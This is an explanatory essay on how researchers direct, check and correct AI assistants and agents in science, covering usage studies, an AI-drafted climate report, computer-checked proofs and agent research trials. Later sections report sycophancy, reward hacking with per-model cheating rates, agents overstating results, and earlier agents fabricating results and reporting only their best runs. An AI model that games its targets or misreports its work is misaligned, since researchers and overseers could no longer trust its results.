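Earlier computer tools left more of the research to people. A web form only passes on a participant's answer, while a language model can write the answer, analyse it and draft the paper about it. Psychologists could test online research by comparing its results with those from a laboratory, where people answered the same questions on paper. If AI helps to produce both sets of results, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the new method works.

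AI also makes errors that are harder to trace. Chang's faulty program swapped the same two columns every time, so finding that one bug explained what was wrong with several papers. An AI agent may process a spreadsheet correctly one day and make a mistake with the same spreadsheet the next. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving and testing the agent's code, but they have no code to inspect when a model has summarised an article or judged which of two explanations is more convincing.

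The dispute over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem is a good precedent for AI-assisted research only where a program can check the work. Ecologists, for example, have no program that can check whether a study measured the right thing.

Some of these differences favour AI. It can search code and data for the mistakes that worried Brookhaven's physicists, whereas an electronic journal couldn't check its articles for errors. AI can also explain an unfamiliar program to the person who has inherited it. The explanation may be wrong, but a scientist in that position in 1965 might have had nobody to ask.

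Researchers also have less time to work out standards than they had with web questionnaires, which changed slowly enough that Gosling's comparison was still useful ten years later. The histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied end in February 2026, and AI agents have improved considerably since then. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the company's study, told Retraction Watch that he could once predict the next year of online sampling with some confidence, but no longer felt able to predict even a couple of months ahead.

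## How researchers specify and correct interactive AI tools

Psychologists could write standards for web experiments because they could see where those experiments went wrong. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a record of what people ask for, what they get back and what they do next. OpenAI and Anthropic have analysed large collections of these records, and Google DeepMind followed 13 climate scientists as they wrote a report with an AI assistant. In all these cases a person kept interacting with the AI, unlike in projects that agents carry out largely unattended.

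### Who supplies the question

In November 2025 OpenAI published case studies of researchers working with GPT-5, a model it has since replaced. In almost every case, people defined the problem, chose the strategy and judged the results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI report suggests GPT‑5 is starting to ease scientists’ daily workloads*. The requests that worked best resembled instructions to a graduate student. For example, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz supplied plots of cell populations and asked GPT-5 to interpret the dose responses, propose mechanisms and outline follow-up experiments. When GPT-5 failed on an equation about black holes, researchers gave it an easier related problem, after which it solved the original. The Decoder also reports that sweeping requests to solve a major problem nearly always produced plausible but wrong answers. The case studies provide examples of good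 technique, but they can't be used to determine how often it works.

Liao and colleagues studied a more everyday kind of use. Their data came from more than 580,000 ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined OpenAI's free plan for academic researchers. An automatic classifier sorted the messages by task, and the research team saw only the labels. Reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's research messages.

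About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had in 36% of the messages about ideas, gave it a specific question to work on in 35%, and asked it to propose the question in 23%. The remaining 6% fitted none of these categories.

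Scientists therefore supplied the question or idea in about seven messages out of ten, but that doesn't mean they originated seven ideas out of ten. A biologist might ask ChatGPT for ten possible projects, pick one and then send twenty messages refining it. One message would count towards ChatGPT and twenty towards the biologist, even though ChatGPT suggested the project. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*).

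People also word their requests differently as they gain experience. In more than 200,000 queries to Asta, a set of AI tools for finding papers and answering scientific questions, users wrote longer and more complex queries than people type into ordinary search engines. Some asked the tools to do whole tasks, such as drafting text or looking for gaps in the literature. More experienced users asked more targeted questions and paid more attention to the papers cited in the answers, though some still typed bare keywords. A targeted question makes the answer easier to check. A doctor who asks whether one drug lowers blood pressure in people over 70 may know which trials should appear and can notice if one is missing.

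### What follow-up requests measure

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise an answer after about a third of their requests, on average. The rate was 38% for writing and communication, and 34% both for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request required more scientific expertise.

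This could mean that scientists supervise ChatGPT most closely where their knowledge matters most. But ChatGPT's answers to specialised requests may be worse or harder to understand, which would lead to more follow-ups even if scientists were no more careful.

Another reason follow-ups are an imperfect measure of supervision is that much of the checking happens outside the chat. Suppose a researcher asks for a script, runs it on data with a known answer, finds a mistake and fixes the line by hand. The chat record contains one request and no follow-up. A second researcher asks three times for different colours in a chart that ChatGPT has drawn from the wrong column. Judging by follow-ups, the second researcher seems far more attentive, but only the first has caught an error.

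The lack of a follow-up is just as hard to interpret, because the scientist may have received a good answer, given up, or missed a mistake. If 20 of 100 answers contain errors, 33 follow-ups could address all 20 of those answers or none of them.

In the survey that accompanied the study, 45.4% of respondents named the time they spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other problem. Respondents still estimated that work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, ranging from 1.35 times for research administration to 2.83 times for coding. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such figures, 许 reports, because people judge their own productivity poorly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. Everyone in the study had chosen to join an AI programme, and the team could not check the labels by hand because it didn't read the messages.

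### Novices and experts

Records of coding sessions can give better evidence of whether the work succeeded, because code passes or fails its tests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Code is an agent, but in these sessions a person gave it a series of instructions and saw the results after each one. Many of the 235,000 users worked in software, and scientists were one of the larger groups among the rest.

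Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and Claude took about ten actions after each one.

Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating has little to do with job titles. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they could state exactly which rules a script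 must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

Anthropic called a session a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passed tests or the user's confirmation. A session ran into trouble if it included errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, as some did.

| Measure | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
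| Claude's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words Claude wrote per instruction | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Part of the gap in the first two rows arises because experts do different work. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% more actions and more than five times the output in the raw figures.

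The success rates in the table already account for similar differences between tasks and users. Most of the improvement is between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Professional programming experience mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This is encouraging for an ecologist who understands the data but has never learned to program.

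The design can't establish that expertise causes success, however, because Claude inferred both from the same transcript. Asking Claude to verify its work is a sign of expertise and passing a test is a sign of success, so a user who asks Claude to run the tests will tend to score higher on both, even if the code is no better. A session that is going badly can also lower the expertise score, because people sound less expert when they are struggling. An experiment could avoid the problem by testing people's knowledge beforehand, giving them all the same task and having someone else grade the results.

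A verified success also doesn't mean that the result is right. The public-health researcher who accepted an average blood pressure of 152, inflated by five 999s, could have thanked Claude and saved the code, and the session would have counted as a verified success. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens after a session, including whether anyone uses the code. A wrong average can stay in a paper for years, whereas software teams often find out quickly when a program fails.

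### From approving to interrupting

An earlier Anthropic study looked at how closely people watch Claude Code while it works. By default, the program asks permission before many of its actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

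Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and approving every action is tedious enough that people may stop reading what they approve. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And people who found Claude hard to control may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so that the users who remain are more confident.

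Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users interrupted to change what they wanted in only 5% of cases, although they may often have done that between steps.

Claude can also ask for a better specification. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Claude could help the public-health researcher by asking what to do about patients who never returned for a second reading, but only if it recognises that deleting them from the data is a choice.

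In software that developers had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% of actions on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. A complex task involves many more actions, so approving every one takes longer, and a person may find it harder to tell from a single action whether the task is going well.

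### A climate report written with an AI assistant

Researchers can see more of what people correct when they have both the AI's first draft and the version experts finally accepted. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) had both for *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, which examines the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat and helps regulate the global climate. Scientists can't rerun the ocean to see whether the currents would weaken, so they have to weigh conflicting evidence from measurements, climate models and traces of past climates.

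Thirteen climate scientists, many of whom had led international climate reports, worked with an assistant based on Google's Gemini for five weeks in late 2025. Only a minority had published on these currents. The assistant could search about 1,660 papers on the subject. The scientists could highlight a passage and tell the assistant what to change, edit the text themselves, or ask questions in a chat.

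The assistant first proposed an outline, which the scientists revised. It then expanded their outline into a full draft with references, and they divided the sections among themselves. The assistant then joined the sections, and a smaller group made the last corrections.

| Stage | AI's version | After the scientists' work | Logged time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 798 words | 2,107 words | 5 h 17 min |
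| Six sections | 3,475 words, 26 references | 8,269 words, 79 references | 33 h 48 min |
| Full report | 7,787 words, 79 references | 7,918 words, 67 references | 7 h 28 min |

Buck and colleagues matched the sentences of the assistant's full first draft with those of the final report. They called the share of draft sentences whose theme survived "retention", and the share of final sentences with no counterpart in the draft "intervention":

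retention = 123 / 131 = 93.9%

intervention = (288 − 120) / 288 = 58.3%

So the scientists kept nearly everything the assistant had raised, but more than half of the final report covered points it had not.

A draft can have high retention and still be wrong, because a sentence can count as retained when its theme stays the same but its message changes. In one matched pair, the draft recommended refining a set of statistical warning signals for a collapse of the currents. The scientists' version recommended moving beyond such signals, which are prone to false alarms, and monitoring physical indicators instead. The draft's sentence counts as retained, although the scientists had largely rejected its advice.

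In the two most important corrections, the scientists contradicted the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and lowered from medium to low the confidence that human activity had caused the weakening. They also added evidence the draft had missed, including measurements of heat passing between air and sea which suggest that the currents have been more stable than scientists thought. Buck and colleagues conclude that the assistant tended to smooth over conflicts in the evidence to produce a single story.

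The scientists made about 80% of these changes by instructing the assistant, and the most common kind of interaction was a comment on a highlighted passage. But Gemini estimated that AI contributed only about 25% of the content of the revisions. If that estimate is roughly right, the scientists usually decided what a passage should say and left the assistant to fit it into the text. However, Gemini was estimating its own contribution, and Buck and colleagues warn that they can't easily validate the result.

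### Time, trust and anchoring

The group logged 46 hours and 33 minutes on the report, about three and a half hours per person. The scientists estimated that a comparable task would take 100 to more than 200 person-hours without AI, or between two and a little over four times as long. Yet four of the 13 separately said that the assistant had made them more than ten times as fast, which would mean a normal time of over 465 hours. Seven chose two to three times, the lowest range anyone chose, which agrees better with the estimates in hours.

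All these figures compare a measured time with a remembered or imagined one, because no second group wrote the report without AI. The log could miss work done outside the tool, such as proofreading on paper, and might include some idle minutes. The result was also only a solid basis for a paper and still had to be finished. Eight participants were satisfied with its quality, and two thought it needed more work.

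None of the scientists fully trusted the assistant; nine trusted it partially and four not at all. Eight noticed sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. This affects correction as well as drafting, because a sycophantic assistant may accept an expert's mistakes as readily as their improvements. Participants also found the assistant weak at combining ranges of numbers from several papers, and it made errors when renumbering references.

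The scientists were less sure about anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards the first answer one sees, here the assistant's draft. Four agreed that it was a concern, three disagreed and six were neutral. Buck and colleagues argue that the draft did not limit the assessment, since the scientists added most of the final content and raised the number of references from 26 to 67.

That is good evidence that the scientists didn't simply polish the draft. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, because people can add a great deal to a plan without asking whether it was the right plan. The scientists kept the theme of 81 of the 82 sentences in the assistant's first outline. The outline may have been sensible enough that any expert would have covered the same ground, or a group starting without an outline might have organised the report around another question. The participants couldn't tell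 which, and finding out would have required a comparison group.

The 13 scientists also co-authored the paper, and Google DeepMind built the assistant they assessed. Their corrections are more convincing than their ratings because anyone can compare the published drafts. But this was one report on one subject by unusually accomplished experts. A less experienced group might have left the claim of full consensus in place.

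### Errors that users catch and miss

Users are good at noticing errors that interrupt the work, such as a program crashing, an agent getting stuck or a chart coming out unreadable. They can also catch a confident statement that contradicts something they know, as the climate scientists did with the supposed consensus. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, also had knowledge to check the tool against when testing Claude Science. Francis told Mackenzie that when the tool suggests next steps for an analysis, it often includes the three Francis already had in mind and adds a couple more. A scientist who arrives with a list can judge the additions against it, but someone without one may not know which suggestions lead nowhere.

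Omissions are much easier to miss. Jerome Lecoq valued Claude Science's record of its sources but found that the tool couldn't read papers behind publishers' paywalls. A reader can check every reference in a review written with the tool and find them all correct, without learning that the best study is missing. Lecoq could get the tool to weigh the quality of papers as well as their number, but only to some extent.

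Ai2, the research institute behind Asta, distinguishes similar problems in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which uses interviews with 17 scientists. Someone reviewing literature with AI needs to check whether the cited papers support its claims and whether it has overlooked conflicting evidence. The first check is tedious but straightforward, because the user has both the claim and the paper. The second requires the user to know the field or search it again. In data analysis, the user needs to find out which methods and files an agent used, because the result may look reasonable even if the agent used the wrong ones.

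Asking the AI to check its work helps with some of these errors. Early testers of Claude Science requested a "replication" button that makes the tool review its own output sceptically, and Francis said this noticeably improved accuracy. A second check is most likely to help when the mistake is visible in the output, such as a wrong calculation, and less likely to when the tool still can't open the missing paper.

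None of these studies counted the errors that users missed, because a usage record or a list of corrections contains only what somebody noticed. A research group could estimate the number by having two people check the same AI output separately. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first checker finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with six in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that an error found by one checker is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both will tend to find crashes and fail to notice absent papers, so more than four errors probably remain.

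## How well AI agents do research with little supervision

The climate scientists caught their assistant's false claim of consensus because they worked through its draft passage by passage. When a researcher delegates a whole project, it matters a great deal how well a person or a program can check the result. Mathematicians have programs that check every step of a proof, and some of the most impressive research AI produced in 2026 was in mathematics.

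### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further checks, which also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

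People had played a much smaller part in a result from a month earlier, a new algorithm for 3-SAT. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a set is satisfied, where each condition involves up to three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

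OpenAI's AI had also refuted the hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The Riemann proof is the clearest case in which checking an answer is easier than finding it. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential to finding the proof, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't have to watch the AI at work, ask how many attempts failed, or wonder whether it glossed over a weak step.

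### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from what was intended. Suppose a mathematician asks an agent to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. Any even number is 1 plus an odd number, so the agent can write a one-line proof that Lean will accept. A person has to read the definitions and the final statement to find the mistake, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

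Somebody also has to decide which statement is worth proving. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The two proofs answer different questions, and a proof checker can't rank those questions by importance.

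People who want to use a correct theorem also have more work to do. The 3-SAT result describes how running time grows as n becomes very large, so an engineer still has to find out whether the algorithm is any faster on problems of ordinary size. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and they now need new support for those results. Authors may not understand their own proofs, so STOC, a leading theory conference, will require a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027.

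### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. The largest test of agents on more open-ended work ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints. According to the Vietnamese news report *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (Báo Mới, 2026), 35 laboratories chose the AI models, topics and budgets for 936 agents. The agents chose the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses. Each typically took one study from literature review to publication while exchanging criticism and code with other agents. They produced 936 studies, all computational and many about language models.

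Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with similar preprints by people, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average scores out of ten.

| Criterion | AI agents' studies | People's preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
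| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education reports that about 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The difference on the related measure of novelty looks much smaller. Agents without human direction tended to study small, freely available models and minor variations on existing tests.

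AI judges may also favour writing by AI. In a November study described below, the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A similar bias here would raise the agents' scores on every criterion. Their lead in rigour could then be smaller than it looks, and their deficit in novelty could be larger.

The judges could also be wrong about rigour because a careful description can accompany faulty code. When the agents assessed studies from the text alone, they often missed errors in the code and overstated null findings, such as by treating a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none. In the final week, one laboratory set up a journal whose AI reviewers also ran the code and data. Báo Mới reports that when reviewers' important objections were tested in this way, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. The article does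 not make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) compared an AI checker with human experts on 30 pieces of research on the inner workings of neural networks. The checker, which ran the code behind the research, found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had identified and another 51 that they had missed. In one case, the code meant to validate a task checked only whether an item appeared on a list. By the two-checker formula, the total would be about 87 × 118 / 67 = 153 failures, some 15 more than the 138 already found. The true number is probably higher, since some faults are hard for both people and the checker to spot.

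Attempts to reproduce human research can fail too. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes an analysis of papers chosen for oral presentation at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, AI agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. Some of the failures may have been due to the agents' own mistakes or missing materials, but it would be unfair to compare agents' studies with an ideal of error-free human work.

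People also had to sort through the 936 studies to find the results that deserved attention. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports the same problem. In a few weeks, groups of agents working on subjects ranging from a single topic to a whole field produced work that the researchers estimated would take them months to review.

The laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and the organisers could not fully verify those reports. Even a small intervention can matter. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent choose its own question within an area that Fujimura set in one or two sentences. The five final runs each produced a complete paper on a laptop with no human input to the research, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop. But over 13 development runs, changes to the sentences that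 set the area coincided with large shifts in what the agent chose to study.

### Why conference acceptance is a weak test

Developers have often tried to show what their agents can do by submitting the agents' papers to conferences. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how a paper by The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, passed blind review at a workshop in 2025 with scores of 6, 7 and 6, from weak accept to accept. Sakana had submitted three papers, and the team behind the system concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. Undark reports that another system, Carl, had three of four papers accepted that year, with varying amounts of human help.

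A workshop acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research, because a developer can generate many papers and publicise only the successes. Reviewers' decisions also depend heavily on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

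Replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge makes testing cheaper, but the results then depend on how lenient the judge is. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of the papers its system wrote met the acceptance standard of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI judge, and treats this as evidence of expert-level research. But when other researchers used several AI reviewers on the same drafts, the Stanford reviewer was the most lenient.

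### Agents given researchers' own questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. Researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's version.

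One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. It could also ask AI reviewers for comments.

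The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This was better than most of the project's collaborators had expected. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, nine had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. People intervened to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable final draft.

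The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they abandoned the promising ones too easily, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and then presented the failures as findings.

Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. An experiment with 20 cases for each method has only about a 6% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, while one with 2,000 cases for each has about a 94% chance. An agent that drops the method after the small experiment has learned almost nothing about whether it works. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, said it was "highly non-scientific" for the agent to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

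The agents had plenty of time and money to do better. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on a method after five. Both used less than half their budget for the model. Both also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected their papers without a full review.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later considered decisive, such as hand-picked examples. But they also raised minor complaints, and the agents treated all the criticisms as similarly important. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the research. When the reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the lenient Stanford reviewer. More AI feedback would probably not have helped much, but a person who told the agents to test an idea properly before dropping it might have changed the whole project.

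The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions also can't represent all AI research. Repeating one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one company's software. Both models now have stronger successors. Kirgis and colleagues provide good evidence about where agents failed in mid-2026, but they can't show that the same weaknesses will last.

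### Inventing a training method

Agents can also struggle when they have a measurable score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model could invent a training technique as useful as one that people had recently published. In the published technique, which the models in the main comparison had never seen, a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

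The agents ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human technique raised a score from 50 to 60, a method with 15% of the gain would raise it to 51.5. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, and a researcher who read only the final report might not have noticed.

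Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human technique, so their results are weaker evidence about agents' ability to invent. The test used just one technique, and agents might come closer to matching people on another. Still, the test shows that a measurable goal isn't always enough. An agent can keep adjusting a method and measuring the effect, but if the advance requires a different method, small adjustments may never lead to it.

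### Epoch AI's own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

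In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had also settled too early. If Epoch graded the models against its own habits, it may have marked down good work that it would have done differently, but its staff at least knew what the work was for. Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

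### What time horizons measure

Results from the evaluator METR seem to point the other way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

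A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so a researcher can't leave it alone with one and expect it to succeed. If a project needed four such tasks and the outcomes were independent, the chance of completing all four at the first attempt would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a program could detect each failure and the model could make up to three attempts at every task, its chance of completing each one would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and its chance of completing all four would be about 59%. But in open-ended work, a model that can't tell a failure from a success has no basis for deciding when to try again.

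Testers also do part of the research when they write a task with a checkable answer, because they choose the question, decide what would count as an answer and make sure that one exists. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide how much evidence was enough, whether a disappointing result justified a new approach, and when a paper was ready. Success on METR's tasks doesn't show how well a model makes those decisions, because the person who wrote the task has already made most of them.

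Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

Still, METR's results suggest that agents' current weaknesses may not be permanent. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. It is uncertain how quickly progress on one kind of task will carry over to the other.

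### Meeting the stated goal and missing the intended one

An agent may meet a researcher's stated target and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a chemist asks for a model that predicts the boiling points of 50 compounds with an average error below 5%. The agent's model is off by 4% on 40 of the compounds and by 24% on the other ten, so its average error is 8%. If the agent leaves out those ten, the average falls to 4%. But the chemist also wanted the model to work on new compounds, and didn't say so.

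AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits a gap between a measure of success and the purpose of that measure. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes data on how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
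| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

At these rates, a laboratory that delegated 200 tasks could expect cheating in about two with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 126 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even two cases could cause trouble if nobody knew which they were. Ordinary research may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact percentages.

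A model that rarely cheats may still misunderstand what its user wants. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about a fifth as often as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Gray Swan, but scored 17 points lower on Epoch AI's tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is an informal judgement and doesn't come from a controlled test. It is compatible with Astra's lower cheating rate, because an agent can follow the rules and still write a polished report on the wrong question.

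Research agents have also misreported their results. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes tests by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues. Two agents from 2025, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, fabricated results when experiments went badly. They also repeated experiments and reported only the best outcome. Shah said finding this took "a lot of sleuthing".

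Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same problem in their agents' code and records and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result, but they failed to answer the question. Screening for dishonesty would therefore not have been enough for either paper. A reviewer would also have had to ask whether the experiments could test the original idea.

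### Who directed the CRISPR-like discovery?

Even when agents find something new, it can be hard to tell how much they did by themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the system did.

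Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

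The agents could have reached the finding independently from public databases, since two groups searching the same data may well find the same thing. A biologist could also have pointed them towards a promising family of enzymes, or told them which of many candidates to pursue. The final report could contain the same DNA sequence in each case. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see the original instructions, any later messages from people, the candidates that the agents rejected and the reasons for choosing this one.

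Mathematicians have had a similar dispute. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the approach behind its fluid-flow proof after hearing about unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The computer check shows that the proof is correct, but not where the idea came from.

Some organisers now ask authors for this information at submission. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI agents, accepted 48 of 314 papers and required each to describe how people and AI had shared the work at every stage, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. Such statements are useful, but they depend on authors remembering and admitting what they contributed.

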